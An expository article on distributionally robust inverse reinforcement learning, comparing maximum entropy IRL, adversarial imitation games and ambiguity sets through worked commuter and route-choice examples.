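# Distributionally robust inverse reinforcement learning: worst-case reward inference from uncertain demonstrations

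## Learning rewards from demonstrations and optimizing against the worst distribution

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical account of what someone wants, from that person's behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes down the reward, and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. IRL is useful when people can perform a task more easily than they can specify it. Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane choice and pedestrian safety, and although both of them could drive, they doubted that they could write down the right weight for each.

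The demonstrator is the person or system whose recorded behavior the learner studies. Most IRL methods use this record largely as given. Distributionally robust methods consider a set of alternatives (other policies the demonstrator might have, other data the learner might have collected, other dynamics of the environment) and look for the reward or policy with the best worst-case performance across the set. The hope is that this reward or policy will also perform acceptably in the true case, provided the set contains it.

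### Decision processes, policies and features

IRL usually describes the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. In IRL the reward is unknown, and the learner typically knows or can estimate the rest.

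A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward, R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

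ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The occupancy measure ρ makes much of the later mathematics tractable. The expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in ρ even though it is a complicated function of π. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s recovers π(a | s). A table of numbers is a valid occupancy measure when no entry is negative and each state's total equals its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it from all states. These conditions are also linear. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) use this linearity in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* to turn a search over policies into a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

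Real problems have too many states for a separate reward in each, so most IRL methods describe states and actions by a short list of features φ(s, a), such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, and assume a linear reward R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). The feature expectation of a policy is the average discounted total of each feature along its trajectories:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)]

The expected return is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return for any weights. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the two returns differ by at most ε. The learner has no direct access to the demonstrator's feature expectations, so it estimates them by averaging over the recorded trajectories.

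That guarantee does not ensure that the learner finds the right weights, and Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that their algorithm may not. It is also relative to the demonstrator, so a learner that matches someone who serves their own interests badly will serve those interests equally badly.

### Why one behavior fits many rewards

A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal, including the one the learner observed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) had to deal with a large set of rewards that would make the same policy optimal, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces inverse reinforcement learning as an ill-posed problem.

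One might expect the trouble to go away if the demonstrator's choices were noisy, because the frequencies of the choices then carry information about how much better one action is than another. They help, but not enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a demonstrator who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to λ times the entropy of the policy (entropy is a measure of how spread out a distribution is). Suppose the learner knows this policy perfectly. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

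f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed policy. The reason is easiest to see by following a trajectory. At each step the demonstrator receives v for the current state and pays γv for the next one. Added up with discounting, the payments cancel in pairs, and only v(s₀) remains, which no choice can alter.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy gives only 30 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 10 free, one value of v for each state. Cao and colleagues also proved that the reward can be determined up to a single additive constant if the learner observes behavior under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments.

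In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that the remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless under the standard models of behavior, as long as the reward is used only in the environment where the learner inferred it. This is not guaranteed in a new environment. For example, two rewards that imply the same route for every trip so far may imply different detours when a road closes.

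### Noisy choice and maximum entropy

To infer anything from behavior, an IRL method needs a rule that links rewards to choices. The Boltzmann-rational model is the usual one, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard assumption about human decisions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a person choosing an option c from a set C:

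P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over all c′ in C

For two options, this reduces to a logistic curve in the difference between their rewards. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random at β = 0 and approach optimal as β increases. With β = 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2. Doubling β and halving all the rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot separate β from the scale of the reward, and researchers commonly fix β at 1.

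A demonstration fits the same model if the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced. Jeon and colleagues point out that nobody observes this set of options, and that a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference. They also justify the exponential form. Among all the ways of choosing whose average reward falls short of the best by a given amount, it is the most random, so it adds the least structure beyond that assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the model as convenient but not the only plausible account of noisy choice. In random-utility models, for example, people maximize a reward altered by random error.

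Maximum entropy IRL reaches nearly the same formula from the other end. Ziebart and colleagues began with feature matching and its own ambiguity: many distributions over trajectories share the feature averages in the data. They chose the one with the highest entropy. The derivation is short. Maximize −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) over distributions on trajectories ζ, require the average feature totals to equal the observed ones, and attach a multiplier θ to that requirement. Setting the derivative to zero gives

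P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where f(ζ) is the feature total of the trajectory and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multipliers θ turn out to be the reward weights. Fitting them means maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the slope of the log-likelihood is the observed feature average minus the model's, so the fit stops improving exactly where the two match. This version holds when actions have certain outcomes. For random transitions the 2008 method multiplies in the transition probabilities and assumes that the randomness has little effect on behavior, which is an approximation.

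The test was large for its time, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the route that maximum entropy IRL rated most likely matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route in 53.0% of cases, against 43.1% for a rule that always predicted the fastest route. A model that applied the Boltzmann model turn by turn reached 50.4%. It agrees with maximum entropy IRL when there is only one decision to make, but the two differ when routes branch unequally. If two of three equally good routes share their first stretch, maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. The turn-by-turn model splits evenly at the first fork, so the lone route gets a half and the others a quarter each.

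### The minimax problem

Everything so far fits a reward to the observed averages or frequencies as if they were correct. Optimization theory has a general name for the alternative. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it as the problem

minimize over x the largest value, over P in 𝒫, of E[ℓ(x, Z)] when Z follows P

Here x is a decision, Z is an uncertain quantity, ℓ is the loss, and 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions over which the decision-maker assumes the worst case. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, this is ordinary minimization of expected loss, which is fragile because it favors decisions that look good partly because of errors in the estimated distribution. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, only the worst outcome matters, and the decision can become far too cautious. Distributionally robust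 optimization uses ambiguity sets between these two extremes. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

One way to build the set, as in Scarf's newsvendor problem, is to include every distribution with certain averages. The other is to start from an estimate, called the nominal distribution, and include every distribution within a chosen distance of it, called the radius. The nominal distribution is usually the empirical one, which gives each recorded observation equal weight. A radius of zero means trusting it completely. Sets built from averages have no radius to adjust, and very different distributions can share the same averages, so a large sample does not by itself make these sets small.

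In IRL, the loss is often an imitation loss, which measures how far the learner's behavior is from the demonstrator's. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021) frames the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy to minimize this loss and an adversary picks the demonstrator's policy to maximize it, subject to agreement with the data. Maximum entropy IRL is the special case with a logarithmic loss. The adversary's policy need not match the real demonstrator's. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, a property called coverage, the true expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case value. Without coverage, this bound may fail.

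### Three ways to measure distance

The shape of the ambiguity set depends on how we measure the nearness of an alternative distribution P to the nominal distribution P̂. The three measures below are all in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues and are stated here for finitely many outcomes.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of |P(z) − P̂(z)| over all outcomes z.

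The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of P(z) · ln(P(z) / P̂(z)) over all outcomes z. It is infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P̂. It is asymmetric, so swapping P and P̂ gives a different number and a different ambiguity set.

If the two distributions are pictured as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a unit of sand takes work equal to the distance it travels. Calculating it therefore requires first choosing how to measure the distance between any two outcomes.

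Suppose a bus is on time on 80% of days, 1 minute late on 10% and 10 minutes late on 10%. Three alternative distributions each move 10 percentage points from "on time" to other arrival times.

| Where the probability goes | Total variation | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute late | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.10 minutes |
| 10 minutes late | 0.10 | 0.045 | 1.00 minutes |
| 2 minutes late, never recorded before | 0.10 | infinite | 0.20 minutes |

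Total variation and KL divergence are the same for a slight delay and a serious one, while the Wasserstein distance differs by a factor of ten. The measures also differ in the last row, because a KL set around recorded behavior can only reweight outcomes already in the record. A total variation set allows some probability to move to any outcome, however remote. A Wasserstein set does too, but less probability can move to more distant outcomes. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) note in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation when every two different outcomes are one unit apart, and that the resulting decisions are rather conservative.

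### A commuter with two routes

We can compare the methods using a small invented example, in which a commuter chooses between two routes to work each morning. Only the short route passes a bakery, where she tends to stop. She takes the short route on 70% of trips. Each trip is a single decision, so the example doesn't involve discounting or transition probabilities.

Let Δ be the reward of the short route minus the reward of the long one, with β = 1. The Boltzmann-rational model says that she takes the short route with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), and solving for Δ gives ln(p / (1 − p)). The observed share yields

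Δ inferred = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

in favor of the short route. Maximum entropy IRL with one feature, equal to 1 on the short route and 0 on the long one, gives the same answer.

Suppose that under her long-run reward, which weighs money and health as she would when she can't smell bread, she would take the short route on only 30% of trips. The true difference is then ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85, so the inferred value is off by 1.69 and has the wrong sign. A learner that plans with the inferred value will send her past the bakery every morning.

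Adjusting β does not fix this, because it changes the size of the inferred difference, 0.85 / β, but not its sign. At any positive β, the model assigns the better of two options a probability above one half. Recording more trips would not help either. With 1,000 trips, the standard error of the observed share is about 1.4 percentage points, and more trips would only reduce this sampling error, making the estimate of 70% more precise. They would not shrink the gap between 70% and 30%, which is systematic bias, a consistent departure of the demonstrator's behavior from what their own reward favors.

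## What the worst case ranges over: behavior, recorded data, dynamics or reward

The commuter's record could mislead a learner in several ways besides the bakery. It may hold too few trips, the GPS may have logged the wrong street, or the learner may have to drive in winter although she drove in summer. Researchers use "robust" for protection against any of these, so two methods called robust may have little else in common. The easiest way to tell them apart is to write out each method's minimax problem and check what the adversary can choose.

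### Four choices for the adversary

The adversary may choose the demonstrator's policy, as in the game of Bashiri and colleagues:

minimize over π the largest value, over π′ in Π(D), of L(π, π′)

L is the imitation loss, and Π(D) contains every policy that agrees with the demonstrations D in certain respects, usually by having the same feature expectations. The adversary can choose any policy in this set but cannot change the dynamics. The set represents the uncertainty that remains when there are few demonstrations. Twenty trips might give a fair estimate of a driver's average speed without showing what she does at most junctions, so the adversary chooses her behavior at the unobserved junctions to make the imitation loss as large as possible. Chen, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, had already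 posed such a game for a narrower class of losses.

Alternatively, the adversary may alter the recorded data. Let P̂ be the empirical distribution of recorded decisions (s, a), and let ℓ(w; s, a) measure how badly the reward weights w explain a decision. The learner then solves

minimize over w the largest value, over Q with d(Q, P̂) ≤ ε, of E[ℓ(w; s, a)] when (s, a) follows Q

where d is a distance such as the Wasserstein distance and ε is the radius. The learner is now choosing a reward, and the rule that links rewards to choices stays fixed. The set stands for measurement noise, such as a GPS point one street away from the car, and for the luck of which trips ended up in the record. Q need not match any policy that the demonstrator could follow, because a faulty recorder can produce combinations of states and actions that no driver could.

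Accurate and plentiful demonstrations can still mislead if the learner acts in a different environment. For a given reward, the robust problem is

maximize over π the smallest value, over P in 𝒫, of w · μ_P(π)

where μ_P(π) is the feature expectation of π when transitions follow P. The demonstrations and the candidate reward stay fixed here. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that uses maximum causal entropy IRL, a version of maximum entropy IRL for random transitions. They give a tight upper bound on how much performance the learner loses, which depends on the ℓ₁ distance (twice the total variation) between its dynamics and the demonstrator's. A mismatch can also spoil the inference itself. If a driver avoids a road because it floods, a learner that assumes dry weather will conclude that she dislikes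 the road.

Finally, the adversary may choose the reward:

maximize over π the smallest value, over w in W, of w · μ(π) − w · μ_E

Here μ_E is the demonstrator's feature expectation, which stays fixed along with the dynamics. The set W represents uncertainty about the reward, since many rewards fit the same behavior. Policies, data and transitions are probability distributions, but a reward is not, so robustness to an uncertain reward is "distributional" only in a loose sense.

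### Syed and Schapire's game against the reward

The best-known version of the reward problem comes from Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They scale every feature to lie between −1 and 1 and assume that the true weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Nonnegative weights mean that the designer already knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never bad. The learner may also randomize, by drawing one policy at the start and following it throughout. Writing ψ for such a mixture, the value of the game is

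v* = the maximum over ψ of the minimum over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

Since the weights sum to 1, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator. The learner therefore maximizes its smallest margin across the features.

This value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the adversary has to commit to a reward first. The learner can then reply with an optimal policy for that reward, which does at least as well as any demonstrator.

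To find a good mixture, Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm. All the features start with equal weight. In each round, the learner computes a near-optimal policy for the current weights and compares its feature expectations with the demonstrator's. The algorithm then reduces the weight of the features where the learner is ahead relative to those where it is behind. After T rounds, the learner draws one of the T policies at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

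V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

where V is the expected return under the true reward and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, this bound has no upper side, so the learner can do much better than a bad demonstrator. It is not cheap, though. With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, returns lie between −10 and 10, and the theorem asks for about 4,800 trajectories to guarantee ε = 1.5, even with no approximation errors. This number is sufficient but may be far more than a learner needs in practice.

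They tested the method in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. Feature matching produced the same collision rate, while the game-playing learner drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Feature matching copied this too, but the game-playing learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

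This result probably came mostly from the signs of the features. Syed and Schapire also ran the game without a demonstrator, by setting μ_E to zero, and the learner again drove at medium speed without collisions. So the hostile driver's demonstrations seem to have added nothing. The fast driver's demonstrations may even have done harm, since the learner kept colliding when it had them but not when it had no demonstrator. This is probably because slowing down would put the learner behind the fast driver on speed, and the adversary could then place all the weight on that feature. Brown and colleagues saw a similar split between relative and absolute performance in their Bayesian treatment of reward uncertainty.

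If the designer does not know the sign of a feature, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator. In the commuter example, if the learner takes the short route with probability q, its return relative to the commuter's is (q − 0.7)Δ per trip. When Δ can be positive or negative, a learner with any q other than 0.7 earns less than she does under some reward, so the learner copies her. A designer who knew that avoiding the bakery was good could send the learner down the long route every time, but the designer cannot learn that from her trips.

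### Combining adversaries

Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, let the adversary pick both a demonstrator policy and a reward:

minimize over π the largest value, over π′ in Π(D) and w in W, of w · μ(π′) − w · μ(π)

In the basic version, Π(D) contains every policy that repeats the recorded action in each recorded state, whatever it does elsewhere. The method does not use how often each state appears in the record. This helps when an instructor dwells on the difficult parts of a task, because the state frequencies in the record then differ from those in normal operation.

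Doko and colleagues give a two-state example in which the demonstrator always takes the same action and the data contain one decision from each state. Methods that match the recorded frequencies can return a policy that sometimes takes a different action, because the demonstrator's policy would not visit the two states equally often. ROIL recovers the right policy whenever the data cover every state.

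Ignoring frequencies also discards evidence. In another of their examples, one action at the start leads to a state with reward 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state with reward −1. All the recorded decisions come from the good state. No recorded decision covers the start, so ROIL splits evenly between the two actions there. Frequency matching could reveal which action the demonstrator took. On a 40-by-40 grid, ROIL worked well whether or not the recorded states followed the demonstrator's frequencies, but it was quite conservative with little data.

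Syed and Schapire combine their reward adversary with pessimism about the dynamics. When the transitions are unknown, the learner estimates them for the state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits often and assumes that all other pairs lead to a "dead state". The number of trajectories required by their error bound then grows roughly with the cube of the number of states.

### What the loss measures

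Two methods with the same ambiguity set can recommend opposite behavior if they use different losses. Imitation loss needs no reward. Suboptimality measures how far the recorded choices fall short of the best choices under a candidate reward. Regret measures how far the learner falls short of either the best policy or the demonstrator under the true reward.

For example, the commuter takes the short route on 70% of trips, although the long route is better for her by 0.85. Suppose a learner always takes one route, and each route is paired with the reward that favors it by 0.85.

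| Loss per trip | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation loss (chance of differing from her choice) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Suboptimality of her choices if this route is better | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Regret under the true reward, relative to the best route | 0.85 | 0 |

Imitation loss and suboptimality both favor the short route, and only regret favors the long one. Regret is also the only one of the three that the learner cannot calculate, because it depends on the unknown reward. Methods that target regret replace the true reward with a set of candidates, so their results depend heavily on which candidates they include. To make ROIL less conservative, Doko and colleagues drop rewards under which the demonstrator looks too far from optimal. In their experiments, they set the threshold to keep 10% of randomly drawn rewards, which improved performance significantly, but their demonstrator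 was optimal. For the commuter, any threshold between 0.25 and 0.59 would discard the true reward and keep the wrong one.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) uses a softer rule, in which the learner keeps a weight on each candidate reward. The learner lowers the weight when the demonstrator's answer is suboptimal under that reward and raises it when the learner's own answer is suboptimal, so a single bad demonstration does not eliminate a candidate. The guarantee still depends on the total reward that the demonstrator gave up, which is zero for an optimal demonstrator. The commuter gives up 0.59 per trip, so her total grows with every trip.

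### Distances, discriminators and return distributions

Some well-known imitation methods sound distributionally robust and are not. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, begin with an adversary that picks the reward under which the demonstrator most outperforms the learner. If the set of rewards contains the negative of each of its members, the largest gap is a measure of distance between the two occupancy measures. For rewards that change no faster than the distance between state-action pairs, it is the Wasserstein distance. Leaving aside a bonus for randomness, their learner solves

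minimize over π the distance W(ρ_π, ρ̂)

where ρ_π is the learner's occupancy measure and ρ̂ is the recorded one. A learner that is robust over a Wasserstein ball would solve

minimize over π the largest value, over ρ with W(ρ, ρ̂) ≤ ε, of L(ρ_π, ρ)

Xiao and colleagues minimize the distance between the learner's behavior and the recorded demonstrations, with no ball of any radius around the recorded data. If the record is wrong, the learner is trained to match it anyway.

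*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) uses no adversary. The method pairs each of the learner's state-action pairs with the nearest recorded ones still available and uses the distances as costs, which gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. It taught a simulated humanoid to run from a single demonstration, which is impressive evidence that it needs little data. But the demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward, so the result does little to show whether the method is robust to a flawed demonstrator.

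The word "adversarial" causes similar trouble with Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They train a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's:

minimize over π the largest value, over D, of E_π[ln D(s, a)] + E_E[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

D(s, a) is the classifier's probability that a state-action pair came from the learner, E_E averages over the demonstrator's pairs, and λH(π) is a bonus for randomness in the policy. With an optimal classifier, the first two terms equal the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. (This divergence is the sum of each distribution's KL divergence from their average.) The learner uses −ln D as its reward and the demonstrator's behavior stays fixed, so the classifier is closer to a reward adversary than to a worst-case demonstrator.

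Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "distributional" in another sense. Most IRL methods infer a single reward value for each state and action, but their method infers a probability distribution. It compares the whole distribution of the demonstrator's returns with the learner's, and in the main experiments it trains the policy on the average of the worst 5% of returns. That average equals the lowest expected return under any reweighting that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely. The reweighting covers bad luck under the reward distribution that the learner has already inferred, but not a different demonstrator or errors in the recorded data.

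In one test, a risk-averse demonstrator chose between a goal with a reliable reward and one with a variable reward, and took the reliable one in 9 of 10 episodes. The method correctly inferred that the other reward was variable. It would presumably have inferred much the same thing if the demonstrator had avoided that goal out of habit.

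## A demonstrator known only by average features

Suppose a learner is given only a driver's average speed, following distance and number of lane changes. Many policies share those averages. In the zero-sum game of Chen and colleagues, which Bashiri and colleagues later generalized, the learner picks a policy π to minimize the imitation loss L(π, π′), and the adversary may pick any π′ whose feature expectation μ(π′) equals the observed one, μ̃. The policies that meet this constraint form the moment set. The learner's own policy does not have to be in it. Bashiri and colleagues assume the worst about everything outside the averages because the usual alternative, filling the gaps optimistically, can go wrong when the demonstrations are noisy.

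### Three routes and one average

The commuter example needs a third route to give the adversary some choice. With only two, her share of trips on the short route determines her whole policy, so an adversary who has to match that share has only one policy to choose.

Suppose a driver can take a free route, a middle route that costs 1 or an expensive route that costs 2. The learner knows only that the driver pays 0.6 per trip on average. On each trip, the learner and the driver each pick a route, and the 0-1 loss is 1 if the routes differ and 0 if they match.

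Let t be the driver's share of trips on the expensive route. To match the average, she must then take the middle route on 0.6 − 2t of trips and the free route on 0.4 + t. Since no share can be negative, t lies between 0 and 0.3. The moment set is therefore a line segment of policies from (0.4, 0.6, 0), where she takes the middle route on most trips, to (0.7, 0, 0.3), where she never takes it.

If the learner picks the three routes with probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂, the two of them agree with probability

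0.4p₀ + 0.6p₁ + (p₀ − 2p₁ + p₂)t

The adversary controls only t. Since the learner's probabilities sum to 1, the bracket equals 1 − 3p₁. If p₁ is below 1/3, the adversary sets t = 0 and the chance of agreement is at most 0.4 + 0.2p₁. If p₁ is above 1/3, the adversary sets t = 0.3 and the chance is at most 0.7(1 − p₁). Both limits are highest at p₁ = 1/3, where t no longer matters. The learner puts the remaining two thirds of the probability on the free route, because the driver takes it 40 percentage points more often than the expensive one whatever t is. The resulting strategy, (2/3, 1/3, 0), agrees with the driver on 46.7% of trips and has a guaranteed loss of 0.533.

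A learner who knew the driver's policy would always take her most frequent route, so the adversary makes the largest of the three shares as small as possible. This happens when 0.4 + t = 0.6 − 2t, which gives t = 0.067 and the policy (0.467, 0.467, 0.067). Against this policy, no learner can get the loss below 0.533. This equals the learner's guarantee, so neither player gains by changing strategy, and their strategies form an equilibrium.

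The learner's own average cost is 0.33, below the observed 0.6. Although the method is built on feature matching, the learner's objective is to guess the driver's route as often as possible, and matching her spending would not help. Other games do give the learner a reason to match. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) describes one in which the adversary picks a reward-like function instead of a policy, and the learner can only reduce its loss by closing the gap with the demonstrator.

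How much protection the learner needs depends on the list of features. If the learner knew no averages, the adversary would take each route a third of the time and the guaranteed loss would be 0.667. If the learner knew the share of trips on every route, the moment set would contain a single policy.

### Why the multipliers act as reward weights

To solve the game in general, we can attach a multiplier to each feature constraint, as in the derivation of maximum entropy IRL. The payoff becomes

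L(π, π′) + w · (μ(π′) − μ̃)

with w chosen to make it as small as possible. If the adversary departs from the observed average of any feature, some w drives the payoff to minus infinity, so the adversary never departs. When the loss is linear in each player's policy, Bashiri and colleagues can change the order of the optimizations:

minimize over w: [the largest value over π′ of the smallest value over π of L(π, π′) + w · μ(π′)] − w · μ̃

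The problem inside the bracket no longer has a constraint, so the adversary can choose any policy. At every step it receives w · φ(s, a), the linear reward that most IRL methods assume, plus the learner's loss, which acts as a bonus for being hard to imitate.

The gradient of the whole expression with respect to w is μ(π′) − μ̃. Minimizing the expression lowers the weight of any feature that the adversary collects too much of and raises the weight of any feature it collects too little of, until the averages agree. Maximum entropy IRL adjusts its weights in the same way.

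In the three-route game, the multiplier on cost is −1/3, so the adversary receives rewards of 0, −1/3 and −2/3 for the three routes. The learner fails to guess these routes with probability 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The reward and the probability add up to 1/3 for every route, so the adversary is indifferent among the routes and can mix them in the proportions that produce an average cost of 0.6.

A multiplier also measures how fast the guaranteed loss changes with the observed average. For observed averages c near 0.6, the guaranteed loss is 1/3 + c/3, so a driver who spends more is harder to imitate. Knowing this rate is useful when the record is short and the average is uncertain. If the learner allows the true average to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the adversary picks 0.7 and the guaranteed loss rises to 0.567. In general, allowing feature expectations within a distance ε of the observed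 ones adds ε times the length of w to the expression being minimized, which pulls the weights toward zero.

Bashiri and colleagues say that the final w plays the role of the reward weights that rationalize the demonstrated behavior. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the derivation uses only the driver's averages and does not require that she was pursuing a reward. Reading w as what she wants requires assuming that her averages reflect what she wants, and any bias in them carries over to the weights. The weights also depend on the loss. In the three-route example, 0-1 loss gives a weight of −0.33 on cost, and logarithmic loss gives −0.64. This changes only the scale when there is one feature, but with several features the choice of loss can change the inferred trade-offs between them.

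### Logarithmic loss gives maximum entropy

Under logarithmic loss, the learner assigns a probability to every trajectory, and its loss is −ln P(ζ) when the demonstrator follows trajectory ζ. The loss is 0.69 if the learner gave that trajectory a probability of 50%, 4.6 if it gave 1%, and infinite if it gave zero. Bashiri and colleagues prove that the learner's best strategy in this version of the game is maximum entropy IRL.

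The underlying result is much older than IRL. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, credit it to Topsøe's work in the 1970s and give a short proof. Let P*(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z be the maximum entropy distribution, with θ chosen so that the average feature totals equal the observed ones, f̃. Taking the logarithm removes the exponential, so for any demonstrator Q in the moment set,

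E_Q[−ln P*(ζ)] = ln Z − θ · E_Q[f(ζ)] = ln Z − θ · f̃

If the learner announces P*, its loss is the same for every demonstrator Q with the right averages, so the adversary can't increase it. If the learner announces a different distribution P, the adversary can choose P* as the demonstrator, and the loss is then higher by the KL divergence of P* from P. This divergence is positive, so P* alone minimizes the worst-case loss.

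The same equation shows why P* has the highest entropy in the set. The entropy of Q is the lowest logarithmic loss any learner could achieve against Q, so it cannot exceed the loss of P* against Q, which is the entropy of P*.

In the three-route example, the maximum entropy probabilities are proportional to 1, x and x² for some x. An average cost of 0.6 requires 1.4x² + 0.4x − 0.6 = 0, so x = 0.527 and the probabilities are about (0.554, 0.292, 0.154). The logarithmic loss is 0.975 for every driver in the moment set.

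This gives the exponential formula a second interpretation. The Boltzmann-rational model uses it to describe how people choose. Here it is the most cautious prediction for a learner who knows only some averages and is scored by logarithmic loss, so one can use it without believing that people choose that way. But this justification depends on having a reason to care about logarithmic loss. Grünwald and Dawid mention data compression and a type of gambling as problems where it is clearly the right loss, but few people would consider it clearly right for driving. They also decline to endorse the worst-case approach, which has problems of its own, and point out that maximizing entropy is incompatible with Bayesian updating.

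The proof by Bashiri and colleagues has a limitation when transitions are random. It lets both players choose any distribution over trajectories, which includes distributions that no policy could produce, because a driver cannot choose to have light traffic. Charging the learner only for the actions, −ln π(a | s) at each step with the usual discounting, avoids this. The best policy is then the one from maximum causal entropy IRL, which has the form

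ln π(a | s) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s)

for some function V of the state. The V terms cancel along a trajectory, as v did in the result of Cao and colleagues, so the expected loss is again the same for every demonstrator in the moment set.

### Other losses and their entropies

For other losses, the role of entropy falls to a quantity that statisticians call generalized entropy:

H(π′) = the smallest value over π of L(π, π′)

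A policy's generalized entropy measures how hard a demonstrator following it would be to imitate, even for a learner who knew the policy. It is the ordinary entropy under logarithmic loss, one minus the probability of the most likely choice under 0-1 loss, and the variance of the demonstrator's position if the loss is the squared distance from that position. When the game has an equilibrium, the adversary's policy is the one in the moment set with the highest generalized entropy.

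This explains why the two methods assign different probabilities to the three routes. Under 0-1 loss, only the probability of the driver's most frequent route affects how hard her choice is to guess. The adversary therefore makes the free and middle routes equally likely and uses the expensive one just enough to keep the average at 0.6. Ordinary entropy also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread, and it falls sharply when an option becomes very rare, so the maximum entropy policy gives the expensive route 15% instead of 7%.

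The table compares four policies that the learner might follow.

| Learner's policy | Free | Middle | Expensive | Average cost | Worst 0-1 loss | Worst logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to 0-1 loss | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.533 | infinite |
| Maximum entropy | 0.554 | 0.292 | 0.154 | 0.60 | 0.603 | 0.975 |
| Copy of the adversary's policy | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0.60 | 0.653 | 1.346 |
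| Always the free route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | infinite |

For every driver in the moment set, maximum entropy has a higher 0-1 loss (between 0.566 and 0.603) than the robust policy. Under logarithmic loss, maximum entropy does better, because the robust policy gives zero probability to a route that the driver may well take. So it is misleading to call maximum entropy IRL robust without naming the loss.

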